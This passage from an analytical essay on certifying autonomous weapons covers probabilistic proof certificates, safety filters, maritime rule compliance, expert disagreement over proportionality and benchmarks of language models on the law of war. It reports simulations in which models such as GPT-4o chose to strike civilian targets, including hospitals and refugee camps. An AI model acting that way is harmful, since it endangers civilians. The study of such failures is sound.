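Even a short formula can contain a mistake. Suppose the machine must hold fire after an abort order until the commander reactivates it, and an engineer writes G(abort → (¬fire U reactivated)). In the standard definition, *a* U *b* also requires *b* to happen eventually, so a machine that obeyed the order and was never reactivated would violate the formula. Logicians have a weaker "until" without this requirement, but a lawyer who read only the English sentence would not know which one the engineer had used.

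A single run either satisfies a formula or doesn't. A stochastic policy can produce many different runs from the same starting point, so engineers ask how probable the satisfying runs are. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of requiring G ¬collision with a threshold of 0.99, which means the probability of never colliding must exceed 0.99. For a car, this would limit the violation rate to 1 per cent per trip.

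### A certificate for a patrol

Suppose an armed robot patrols next to a forbidden zone, such as the grounds of a hospital, and the rule is G ¬zone, meaning that it must never enter the zone. At each step it continues its patrol with probability 0.90, ends the patrol lawfully with probability 0.08, and enters the zone with probability 0.02. The probability of entering the zone can combine chance in the policy with chance in the terrain. For example, the policy might turn east 4 per cent of the time, on ground where half of such turns lead into the zone.

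Let *x* be the probability that the patrol ends in a violation. If the robot is still patrolling after one step, its chances are the same as before, so

*x* = 0.90*x* + 0.08 × 0 + 0.02 × 1

and *x* is 0.20. A risk of 2 per cent per step becomes 20 per cent per patrol because a patrol lasts ten steps on average.

With three states, anyone can solve this equation. A large system may have far too many equations to solve, but an engineer can still guess a bound and check it. The engineer gives each state a value, which here is 0.2 for patrolling, 0 for having ended lawfully and 1 for being in the zone. These values form a proof certificate if they meet three conditions:

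- No value is negative.
- The value in the forbidden zone is at least 1.
- From every other state, the expected value after one step is no higher than the current value.

From the patrolling state, the expected value after one step is 0.90 × 0.2 + 0.08 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.2. After a lawful end, the value stays at 0.

The expected value starts at 0.2 and never rises. Each run in which the robot has entered the zone counts as 1, and no run counts as less than 0, so the expected value is at least the probability that the robot has entered the zone. The probability of a violation is therefore at most 20 per cent, however long the patrol lasts. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected value never rises a supermartingale. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) builds on a general form of this rule.

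Anyone can check the certificate without knowing how the engineer found it. A value of 0.3 for patrolling also passes, because the expected value after one step is 0.29, but shows only that the violation rate is at most 30 per cent. A value of 0.1 fails, because the expected value rises to 0.11.

For systems with finitely many states and a broad class of requirements, Abate and colleagues prove that a certificate giving the exact probability always exists. In infinite systems, certificates can get as close to the exact probability as desired, but a particular certificate may give a loose bound. In their example, a counter starts at 10 and moves up by one with probability 0.51 and down by one with probability 0.49. Its chance of ever reaching zero is about 67 per cent, but one of their certificates proves only that the chance is at least 62 per cent.

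Rules that depend on earlier events need a larger model. For the rule about abort orders, the model's state must record whether an order is in force. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) combines the model with a small automaton that keeps track of the formula, and searches for a certificate for the two together. Such a certificate can show that the formula holds with at least a given probability, and the method applies to any formula in this logic. The paper tests it on random walks, in which a point moves back and forth along a line by random amounts.

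Human Rights Watch has argued that formal verification is difficult to apply to probabilistic systems. It is difficult because engineers have to know the probabilities and because realistic systems have a great many states. Random actions do not in themselves make it difficult, since the proof for the patrol treats the policy's random choices in the same way as chance events on the ground.

### Filters

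Engineers can put a separate program between a learned policy and the machine, and prove something about that program instead of proving that the policy behaves well. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) lists three ways such a filter can work. It can replace a forbidden action with a safe one, correct it to a nearby safe one, or remove the forbidden actions before the policy chooses. Removal works even when a network gives every action some tiny probability, because the filter sets the probability of forbidden actions to exactly zero and scales up the rest.

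Filters can also be imperfect. Suppose one turns 95 per cent of the robot's moves into the forbidden zone into continuing the patrol. The probability of entering the zone at each step falls from 0.02 to 0.001, and the probability of continuing rises from 0.90 to 0.919. The equation becomes

*x* = 0.919*x* + 0.001

so *x* is 0.001/0.081, or about 1.2 per cent. The violation rate falls by a factor of about 16, although the filter stops nineteen out of twenty forbidden moves. This is because each blocked move prolongs the patrol and gives the robot more chances to enter the zone. If the filter ended the patrol instead, the rate would be exactly 1 per cent.

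The calculation assumes that the filter has the same 95 per cent chance of working at each forbidden move. Suppose instead that it locates the zone by satellite navigation, works perfectly on 95 per cent of patrols, and fails completely on the other 5 per cent because someone is jamming the signal. The average violation rate is then 1 per cent, almost the same as before. But on a jammed patrol the rate is still 20 per cent, and an enemy can decide which patrols to jam.

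A filter also has to account for risk that builds up. Bouton and colleagues studied a car turning left at a junction without traffic lights, with another car and a pedestrian nearby. For each action, they calculated the probability of never colliding if the car behaved as safely as possible afterwards. The filter allowed any action whose probability was above the threshold. If no action qualified, the car took the safest one.

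This procedure does not guarantee the threshold for a whole trip. Suppose one action carries a 0.5 per cent risk of collision and otherwise leaves the car where it was, and another ends the trip safely. The risky action passes a threshold of 0.99, since the car could take it once and then end the trip safely. But it passes at every later step for the same reason, and after 100 steps of taking it the chance of a collision is 39 per cent. A certificate would have exposed the problem, because with a starting value of 0.01, the risky action raises the expected value to almost 0.015, which breaks the third condition.

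Filters suit weapons better than cars in one respect, because a weapon that has not yet fired can nearly always hold fire, while a car in a junction may have no safe action left. Holding fire may expose soldiers to danger, but it does not break the rule of distinction.

### Neural certificates

In reality, the robot has infinitely many possible positions and speeds, so engineers cannot list a value for each state. They need a function that calculates one, such as a neural network. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how two programs can produce such a network. A learner trains the network on a sample of states until it appears to meet the conditions. A verifier then searches the entire range of states for one where the network fails, and the learner trains it further on any such counterexample. The finished network can be opaque, because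 checking a certificate does not require understanding it.

The verifier needs full knowledge of the model, but Abate notes that AI components are black boxes, which engineers know only through their inputs and outputs. He also sees an acute need for methods that can handle larger systems.

The number of dimensions severely limits these methods. A dimension is one of the numbers needed to describe a state. Krasowski and Althoff use four to describe a ship: two for its position, one for its heading and one for its speed. If an engineer divides each dimension into 100 parts, a system with two dimensions has 10,000 cells to check, one with five has ten billion, and one with ten has 10²⁰.

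In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) studied systems that move continuously under random disturbances and have to reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. They obtained a complete guarantee in five dimensions, while an earlier method had been tried only on two-dimensional examples. They calculate the worst possible breach of the certificate's conditions in each cell of the state space and train the network until every breach is zero. To reduce computation, they split the cells with the largest breaches and merge others.

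Their certificate assigns each state a value, which must be at most 1 at the start and at least β in the unsafe region. The expected value must fall at every step until the system reaches the goal or the unsafe region. The probability of success is then at least 1 − 1/β. A β of 5 therefore proves a success probability of at least 80 per cent, and multiplying all the values in the patrol example by five gives this case. Proving 99 per cent requires a β of 100.

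For systems with at least ten dimensions, Kong and colleagues check the conditions only at randomly sampled states. This lets them conclude with high confidence that the conditions hold everywhere except in a small region, which they can shrink by taking more samples. The conditions may fail inside that region, and if they do, the bound on the violation rate may fail too. A certifying authority should therefore treat this result as statistical evidence about a certificate rather than as a proof.

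Network size is the other bottleneck. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) studies barrier functions, which mark out a region that a system can always stay inside. Older verifiers work with the network's exact equations and slow down badly as it grows. Vertovec and colleagues instead put linear bounds on the network's output and slope, and split the region further wherever the bounds are too loose. They verified larger networks than the older methods could, but the systems they studied had no random disturbances.

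Training may already produce part of what a certificate needs. In reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error from rewards, the software often estimates a value function, the total reward expected from each state. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove that with suitable rewards and under certain conditions, this function can be converted directly into a certificate. Their result covers policies that choose actions at random, but only for requirements that the policy satisfies with probability 1. They confirmed the result on a simulated grid with a finite number of positions.

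All these systems are small compared with the vehicle-hunting machine. A black-and-white image from a one-megapixel camera consists of a million numbers, so a method that works only up to five or ten dimensions cannot take the image as the state. Such a method could prove something about how the machine moves, but not about which vehicles it recognizes.

Long missions cause a different problem. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that must stay in a bounded safe region while Gaussian noise disturbs it at every step. Very large disturbances are rare but always possible, so the probability that the system stays inside forever is zero. A certificate for such a system therefore has to cover a limited period, which is another reason to set a time limit for an autonomous weapon.

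### Ships and aircraft under formal rules

Krasowski and Althoff applied a filter to real legal rules. The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea specify which of two ships must give way and how. An overtaking ship, for instance, must keep clear of the other, which must hold its course and speed. The researchers translated the rules for two powered ships on the open sea into temporal logic with time limits, and ranked them so that an emergency manoeuvre takes priority over the ordinary rules.

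They then built a filter that works out which rule applies at each moment and which of the ship's 49 possible actions would comply with it. When the ship has to give way, the filter searches sequences of turns and accelerations and keeps only those that avoid the other ship's predicted path. The learned policy, a small network with two layers of 64 neurons, chooses among the remaining actions. The researchers proved that this procedure satisfies their formulas, whatever the network has learned.

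They trained ten copies of each policy on simulated encounters and tested them on 600 others:

| Policy | Reached its goal | Collided | Rule violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules in training, no filter | 86.8 per cent | 3.13 per cent | 2.65 |
| Rewarded for following rules, no filter | 90.7 per cent | 2.85 per cent | 2.24 |
| Rewarded for following rules, filter added later | 47.6 per cent | 0 | 0 |
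| Trained with the filter | 86.3 per cent | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding the policy for following the rules hardly reduced violations, while the filter eliminated them. But when the researchers added the filter only after training, the ship reached its goal barely half as often as before. They think it ended up in situations that were rare in training. An army that added a filter to a finished weapon could have the same problem, and might then be tempted to loosen the filter.

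The researchers also tested the policies on 49 real encounters from a month of shipping data off the US coast. Without the filter, the first two policies each collided in two of 490 runs (0.41 per cent). With the filter, there were no collisions. So few collisions would be weak evidence on their own, but the claim about rule violations rests on the proof, not on the number of runs.

The proof does not cover collisions. The regulations require a ship to act in an emergency but do not specify which action minimizes the risk. Krasowski and Althoff therefore could not formally specify or verify the emergency manoeuvre. They designed a manoeuvre that seemed sensible and observed no collisions in the tests.

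The proof also assumes that the ship knows the other vessel's position and speed without error, and that there are only two ships. With three, the regulations can require a ship to hold its course for one vessel and turn away for another, and no rule sets which duty takes priority. The researchers think regulators have to decide this. The researchers also had to choose numbers that the regulations leave open, such as 20 degrees for a turn large enough for other ships to notice. They tuned these numbers by hand so that the rules could be satisfied together, but left it to future work to prove that this is always possible.

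Althoff later worked on similar rules for roads. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) covers three German motorway rules. It takes its formulas for keeping a safe distance and overtaking on the right from earlier work, and adds a new one for obeying no-overtaking signs. The method uses the degree of compliance as a reward, which makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out. German law lets a driver pass on the right of a queue in the left lane, but only at slightly higher speed, and a programmer has to decide what "slightly" means. The paper also leaves out some of the exceptions to the rule on overtaking on the right, because its data did not include enough road markings and ramps. A proof based on this version would cover a simpler rule than the one in force.

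In 2011 Matt Webster, Michael Fisher and colleagues at the University of Liverpool checked a prototype decision program for an unmanned aircraft against a few of the Rules of the Air, which pilots must follow. One rule requires an aircraft to turn right if another is approaching head-on, and another forbids taxiing without permission. The researchers used model checking, in which a computer explores every state the program can reach. This was practical because the program consisted of explicit rules written by people and had no trained network. They later combined the method with a flight simulator.

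The proved properties were about the program's beliefs, meaning its stored information about the world. For example, if the program believes an aircraft is approaching head-on, it will decide to turn right. If the radar misses the aircraft, the program never forms that belief, and flying straight on is consistent with the proof.

### Where the proof stops

The same gap is much more serious for a weapon. An engineer could prove G(fire → classified as military) for the vehicle-hunting machine by adding a filter that blocks shots at vehicles classified as anything else. In the trial described earlier, the machine attacked all ten ambulances. If the network had classified them as military, every attack would have satisfied this formula.

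The law applies to the vehicle's actual status, so the formula that matters is G(fire → military). Nobody can prove it from the software alone, because "military" and "civilian" describe people and objects in the world, and the software has only sensor readings. Even a perfect image may not settle the status of a civilian truck that an army has borrowed. Engineers can add a classification error rate to the model, but they have to get that rate from trials, so the proof is no more certain than the trials.

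The proof also takes the probabilities of other events in the model as given, and these may be wrong. Suppose the patrol robot enters the forbidden zone with probability 0.03 per step, rather than the 0.02 assumed in the model, and continues with probability 0.89. Its violation rate is 27 per cent. The certificate for 20 per cent is still a correct proof about the original model, but it is wrong about this robot.

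Engineers can allow for some of this uncertainty. In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) point out that people rarely know such probabilities exactly, and construct certificates that hold for a range of them. They tested their method on random walks. In the patrol example, a value of 0.28 for the patrolling state works for every per-step risk up to 0.03, as long as the chance of a lawful end stays at 0.08. Mallik and Žikelić consider only deterministic policies, but engineers can apply the method to a fixed stochastic policy by including the policy's choices in the model's probabilities, as the patrol example does. Somebody still has to justify the range, and an enemy may be able to push the true probability outside it.

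Proportionality is harder still, because there is no specification to verify against. An engineer could write G(attack → harm ≤ *k* × advantage), where harm is the expected number of civilian deaths and advantage is a score for the target. Suppose a strike is expected to kill three civilians and the target scores 10. The formula forbids the strike if *k* is 0.2 and permits it if *k* is 0.5. A computer could verify two weapons, one for each value of *k*, and only the second would be allowed to attack. The treaty provides no value for *k*, no scale for military advantage, and no indication that a fixed ratio is the right approach.

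The roboticist Ronald Arkin tried to program such judgments in the late 2000s, with funding from the US Army. His "ethical governor" was a filter between an armed robot's decision software and its weapon. It allowed an attack only if the attack broke no programmed prohibition and a programmed obligation required it. In one simulation it withheld fire from fighters who had gathered in a cemetery, a protected site. To assess proportionality, it estimated the damage from different weapons and aiming points and compared it with a limit that depended on the target's military importance. People had to supply that limit, the prohibitions and the obligations. The governor is now mainly of historical interest, but filters like the one on the ship occupy the same place in the system.

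### Rules that can be proved

Supporters of formal verification can reply that many useful rules do not contain words like "civilian" or "excessive". An engineer can state precisely that the machine must not fire outside a boundary, after a deadline, more than a set number of times, or at any point within 500 metres of a listed hospital. For such rules, a proof can support even the strongest of the three claims a certificate might make, that no act of the system will breach the rule. The proof holds however strange the network is and however its random draws turn out, because the filter blocks any shot that would breach the rule.

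The proof has to allow for physical errors. If the machine's estimate of its target's position can be wrong by up to 20 metres and its missile can land up to 10 metres from the aiming point, the filter must keep every aiming point at least 30 metres inside the boundary to guarantee that the missile lands inside. If the blast must stay inside too, the filter must add the blast radius to that margin. Jamming could make the position error larger than 20 metres, so engineers would also have to show that the machine detects jamming and stops firing.

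Such proofs are legally useful because they concern the limits that reviewers and diplomats have proposed. The expert group's 2025 draft includes limits on area, duration and number of engagements, which engineers can write as conditions on coordinates, a clock and a counter. A commander who judges in advance that an area contains only enemy tanks needs to know that the machine will stay there. Otherwise, it could strike outside the area, where even excellent intelligence about the area would not apply.

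Staying within these limits does not make a strike lawful. A machine that never leaves its area can still attack an ambulance inside it. A list of protected sites can cover a hospital whose location the army knows, but not an aid station that medics set up in a school that morning. A proof about boundaries is more useful the more the operating conditions guarantee that everything in the area is a lawful target. It would be very useful on an uninhabited island with radar sites, but much less useful in a city.

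### Proofs written by AI

The traditional objection to formal verification is its cost. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, matched its specification. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. Each software update may require new proofs, and a weapons manufacturer could reasonably say that it could not afford this much work every time.

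AI systems that write long machine-checked proofs are making expense a much weaker reason for not proving that a weapon stays inside its boundary. A proof checker is a fairly small program that confirms each step, so the ministry does not have to trust the AI, or even read the proof. Certificates have the same advantage, since checking the value of 0.2 for a large system takes little effort, even though finding it may take an enormous amount. AI could also find arguments that avoid dividing the states into billions of cells, which might raise the limit of five dimensions.

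Making proofs easier to produce does not help when the statement is false. If the network does fire on ambulances, no AI can prove that it doesn't, although a failed attempt may turn up a useful counterexample. Engineers also still need field trials to measure the real machine and check whether the model describes it.

The specification problem also remains. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formula, but not that the formula means what the law means, because the law is not written in temporal logic. AI could help by drafting several versions of a rule and finding situations where they disagree. For the abort rule, it could show the lawyers a machine that obeys the order, never fires again and still violates the formula. The lawyers would then know which version of "until" they wanted. On questions about a borrowed truck or an excessive number of deaths, the lawyers would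 first have to agree on the answer themselves.

An automatically generated proof can also succeed for a useless reason. The formula G(labelled civilian → ¬fire) is true of any machine that never applies the label "civilian", so a checker would accept the proof even if the machine fired on everything it detected.

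## Whether experts agree on the right answer

To score a weapon on proportionality, testers need an answer key, which requires experts who agree on whether the expected civilian harm from a given planned attack is excessive.

The experiment in *Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such agreement exists by questioning 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 members of the American public. An earlier research report in Hebrew, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), sets out the scenarios and results.

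### A headquarters and an air base

Each participant read about two attacks in an invented war. Country B has invaded country A without justification. After two weeks of heavy losses, A's army has a chance to bomb B's general headquarters, and the chance will probably be gone tomorrow. The other target is a fairly small air base, one of three that B uses. Both targets are close to densely populated areas, and A cannot gain the same advantage in a less harmful way.

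Participants who accepted a target as legitimate then had four options. They could allow the attack only if it put no civilians at risk, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians would die, give the highest number of civilian deaths they would accept, or decline to give a reasoned answer. Before answering, some groups read that the army expected about 30 civilian deaths.

Academics and officers understood the rule well in the abstract. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the rule requires when one target is worth more. But the numbers they filled in were far apart:

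| Civilian deaths accepted | Headquarters: median (middle half of answers) | Air base: median (middle half of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 50 (15–100) |
| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 50 (20–100) |
| Public | 47.5 (10–100) | 40 (12–100) |

A few answers were so large that the academics' average for the headquarters was 2,027.

If the army expected a strike on the headquarters to kill 100 civilians, at least half of the academics who gave a number would allow the strike, but more than half of the officers would not. A ministry could therefore mark the strike as lawful if the academics supplied its answer key, but would mark it as excessive if the officers did.

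As a rough standard, Statman and colleagues considered agreement reasonable if the width of the middle half of the answers did not exceed the median. They divided the academics and officers into Americans and non-Americans, and none of the four groups met the standard. Non-American academics came closest, with a width-to-median ratio of 1.15 for the headquarters, compared with 5.43 for American officers. Americans also tended to accept more deaths. The researchers suggest that these two findings are related, because people distinguish less finely between large numbers than between small ones. Academic field and combat experience made no real difference.

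The researchers conclude that the rule may not reliably protect civilians even when both sides try to follow it. They add that experts who disagree this much are poor judges of an attack after it has happened.

The study has some weaknesses as evidence about experts in general. Only 66 of the 289 academics and 99 of the 234 officers gave a number for the headquarters. The ratio also leaves out everyone who chose an extreme answer, which makes the public seem to agree more than it did. For the headquarters, the public's ratio is 1.9, compared with 3.6 for academics and 3.4 for officers, although the public was much more divided over whether to give a number at all.

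### Replies to the experiment

Two Israeli law professors replied in the same Hebrew report. Amichai Cohen argues that the researchers misjudged how the rule protects civilians. He says the drafters left "excessive" vague on purpose, and the rule protects civilians mainly by making commanders take care. They have to gather intelligence, plan to reduce harm, warn civilians where possible, leave the decision to whoever knows most, and investigate afterwards. Cohen notes that international criminal courts have never convicted anyone purely because the number of deaths was too high. In the few convictions for disproportionate attacks, the attackers had also failed to take precautions.

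Cohen's reply would make certification easier in one way, since an auditor can check whether an army gathered intelligence or issued a warning. But a machine that has to decide by itself whether to fire still needs some limit on civilian harm after taking every precaution.

Mordechai Kremnitzer attributes part of the disagreement to the vague rule and part to conflicting moral intuitions, which range from rejecting any civilian deaths to accepting any number for a large enough gain. He also notes that participants may have made different guesses about how much the attack would help A's army. This objection is important because the scenarios gave the headquarters "considerable" strategic value but left its effect on the war uncertain. Two officers with identical views of the law could answer 30 and 200 because one thought the enemy would have a new headquarters running within days. A test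 with more detailed scenarios might therefore find more agreement. Kremnitzer's suggestions include holding mock trials to build up precedents and, where possible, expressing military advantage as lives saved.

Experts can also disagree about hard cases and still agree about clear ones. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman accept this in their response, reporting that experts agree when the expected harm is very small or very large relative to the target's value. They think the drafters may have had only such extremes in mind, and they would have courts convict only in rare cases. But they also believe that most attacks fall between the extremes. The experiment covered only two targets and did not establish this.

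In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan says the missing piece is a coefficient for converting military value into permitted deaths, and that "nobody can actually say what this number should be". An engineer would need the same coefficient, *k*, for a formal specification. A later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance at all. It proposes approaching the rule through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character and good sense of the person acting. That may be sound advice for training officers, but it gives someone who tests machines very little to measure.

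### Two panels and 100 cases

Suppose two panels of experts label the same 100 planned strikes as proportionate or excessive. They agree on 80 and disagree on 20. The ministry requires a machine to match the labels at least 90 per cent of the time, and two machines take the test:

| | Matches panel A | Matches panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1: wrong on 10 of the 80 agreed cases, sides with panel A on all 20 others | 90 | 70 |
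| Machine 2: right on all 80 agreed cases, sides with panel B on all 20 others | 80 | 100 |

If the ministry uses panel A's labels, it approves the machine that made ten mistakes on cases where everyone agreed and rejects the machine that made none. If it uses panel B's labels, it does the opposite. In this case, whether a machine passes depends more on which panel the ministry chose than on how the machine performed.

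The disagreement also limits how well any machine can score. In each disputed case, a machine can match only one of the panels, so its two percentage scores can't add up to more than 180. A machine that scores 100 per cent with one panel scores 80 with the other, and no machine can score above 90 with both.

Some lawyers would reply that the disputed cases have right answers and that one panel is simply mistaken. In that case the testers have what statisticians call label noise, meaning errors in the answer key. Let *q* be the machine's true error rate and *e* the key's. If the two kinds of error are independent, the measured error rate is

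*m* = *q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e*

If the answer key is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, a perfect machine appears to be wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a machine with a true error rate of 2 per cent appears to be wrong 11.6 per cent of the time. Testers who know the key's error rate, *e*, can calculate the machine's true error rate, *q*, from the measured rate, *m*, using *q* = (*m* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*). But they rarely know *e* exactly. If it could be anywhere between 9 and 11 per cent, a measured rate of 11.6 per cent fits any true rate from 0.8 to 3.2 per cent. Testing more cases would not narrow that range, so such a key could never support a claim like one violation in 5,000.

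Panels can disagree even if their members come from the same profession. If 60 per cent of officers would allow a certain strike, a random panel of three allows it by majority vote about 65 per cent of the time. Two such panels give opposite answers 46 per cent of the time, and two panels of eleven still do so 37 per cent of the time. Very large panels would nearly always agree, but their answers would show only what most officers think.

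### Ways around the disagreement

Testers could score only the clear cases. On the 80 agreed cases in the example, Machine 1 is right 87.5 per cent of the time and Machine 2 is always right, so Machine 2 scores higher whichever panel the ministry prefers. The certificate would then cover only clear cases, and the machine would have to identify the disputed ones. Testers could check this by keeping the 20 disputed strikes in the trial and requiring the machine to hold fire or refer the decision to a person. However, an army may not want a weapon that holds fire in a fifth of its engagements.

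Another remedy is to accept a range of answers. For the headquarters, the middle half of the officers' answers runs from 30 to 200 deaths. If any limit in that range earns a pass, two machines could both pass even though one accepts more than six times as many civilian deaths as the other. Many of the officers would fail their own test, since about half of their answers lie at or beyond the ends of the range. A stricter version would use only the lower end, so that the machine attacks only when at least three-quarters of the officers would. The limit for the headquarters would then be 30 deaths with officers on the panel, 50 with academics and 10 with the public, so the choice of panel would still matter a great deal.

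The testers could also score only the estimate of civilian harm, which a trial can measure, and leave out the judgment of whether the harm is excessive. For example, they could put heated dummies in buildings near a target and compare the machine's count with the actual number. A commander would then set the limit on civilian harm for each mission, and the machine would have to stay below it. Of the three remedies, this one gives the most reliable evidence about the machine, but it leaves the legal judgment entirely to the commander. It also works less well for military advantage, because even if planners expressed the advantage as lives saved, as Kremnitzer suggests, nobody could observe how many people would have died without the attack.

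DARPA, the US military's research agency, is paying for work on such measurements. In late 2024 it chose seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales, for a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). They are to develop benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme doesn't build or approve weapons. The amount of disagreement among experts would be an obvious thing to include in a scale of difficulty. A good scale would help testers separate clear cases from hard ones, but they couldn't use it to find the right answer to a hard case.

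### Tests of language models

Armies want to use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, for planning, so researchers have started to test these models on the law of armed conflict. The tests had to deal with the same disagreements, even though the vehicle-hunting machine is not a language model.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on the US military's manual on the law of war, its rules of engagement and its ethics regulation. Average scores ranged from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B, a small model, to 95.4 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Several annotators checked a subset of the questions, and the researchers removed those on which the annotators disagreed, so the test covers clear cases.

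Clear questions can be very easy. One question describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the civilian harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer even if it cannot judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Another question is about the paperwork for a senior officer's financial disclosures. Johns and colleagues warn that a high score does not show that a model is ready for autonomous use, but they also recommend using the test to screen military purchases.

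Models can know a rule and still break it. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 play out an international crisis. The same model controlled all six countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country each turn. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model because its choices varied from run to run:

| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per run |
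|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 |

GPT-4o shared the top score on the multiple-choice test, but in about a third of these simulations it attacked a target such as a hospital, a refugee camp or a residential area. The rate looks much lower when counted per action instead of per run, because a run allows at most 252 actions and 1.50 civilian strikes are about 0.6 per cent of that maximum.

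Drinkall handles legal disagreement by counting two kinds of strikes separately. Strikes on purely civilian targets cross a "red line", while strikes on dual-use targets, such as power plants and railway stations, fall into a "grey zone" because their lawfulness depends on the circumstances. The models differed significantly in red-line strikes but not in grey-zone strikes, where each model averaged about 15 to 17 per run. Drinkall does not claim to compare the models with objectively correct answers. The expected harm per strike on civilian and dual-use targets rose as the simulations went on, which a test of single questions would have missed.

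Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, did try to score proportionality. They asked nine models to plan operations in 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Three experts in military law had broken the legal principles down into checklists, which a panel of three language models used to judge the plans. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0 per cent of the situations that tested compliance, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0 per cent. Three large models with downloadable weights scored between 75.6 and 82.2 per cent, and three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31.0 and 38.5 per cent. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 per cent of the total. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

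Li and colleagues checked the judges by comparing the verdicts of five models with those of human experts on 27 scenarios. The checklists raised the models' average agreement with these experts from 71.1 to 88.9 per cent. Other lawyers might have written different checklists, which the study didn't test. The three judges were also among the nine models under test. Individual judges departed from the experts often enough that the 3.5-point gap between the two leading models means little, but the gap between the large and small models is too wide to explain in this way.

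Compressing the small models to run on weaker hardware sharply reduced their compliance, from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent for Llama 3.2. An army that tests a network for certification and then fields a compressed copy should therefore test the copy too.

Scores also depend heavily on the kind of question. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tests models on human rights scenarios that require several steps of legal reasoning and are annotated by human rights lawyers. The models scored between 0.34 and 0.58 out of 1 overall. These scores are for a different body of law, so they are not directly comparable with 95 per cent on a multiple-choice test, but they are a good reason not to treat that result as legal competence.

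### Testing the person who confirms

Sending hard cases to a person works only if the person notices when the machine is wrong. Psychologists call the tendency to trust an automated aid too much "automation bias". In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent for students who faced the same events without an aid. Students also followed wrong instructions from the aid that contradicted instruments they had been told were fully reliable.

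The participants were students in a simulated cockpit, so an army can't assume that the same percentages apply to trained soldiers. But an effect of this size would matter a great deal for the vehicle-hunting machine. Suppose it proposes to attack ten ambulances and an operator has to confirm each target. An operator who recognizes 97 per cent of ambulances would nearly always stop at least nine of the attacks. One who recognizes 59 per cent would let about four go ahead.

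The operators therefore have to be tested together with the machine, under the time pressure they would face in use. If the machine is right 99 times in 100, an operator who checks 300 targets will see only about three mistakes, too few to measure how often that operator catches them. Testers can plant extra mistakes, but operators who see many of them will become more suspicious than they would be in a war. Testing 100 operators with three mistakes each would be better, because it gives 300 chances to catch a mistake without making any one operator unusually wary, but it takes 100 trained operators away from their other work.

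## What happened when tested systems were used

No army has published both the test results and the combat record of an autonomous weapon controlled by a trained network. The closest public evidence comes from four other systems whose test results and later use are partly known: a cluster munition, an air-defence missile, a program that recommended people as targets, and a fleet of driverless taxis.

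### The M85 bomblet

The M85 is an Israeli bomblet that weighs about 300 grams. An artillery shell opens several hundred metres above the ground and scatters 49 of them. Each should explode on landing, and if it doesn't, a slow-burning fuse should set it off a few seconds later. A bomblet that still fails to explode is called a dud, and it can kill a farmer or a child years later. When governments began negotiating a ban on cluster munitions in 2007, some wanted to exempt bomblets that had a self-destruct mechanism or failed less than 1 per cent of the time, and the M85 was their best example.

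In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared the claimed failure rate of the M85 bomblet with its results. They did the study with Norway's defence research institute for Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organization that clears mines. British commanders who fired the M85 in Iraq in 2003 had assumed a failure rate of 0.74 per cent. In 2006 the Norwegian army fired 192 shells on a test range, and 104 of their 9,408 bomblets (1.11 per cent) were duds. If each bomblet counts as an independent trial, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is about 1.3 per cent.

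Israel used the M85 in southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006. The researchers had clearance teams search several of the places where it had landed, and at three of them they could work out how many shells had opened normally:

| Site | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
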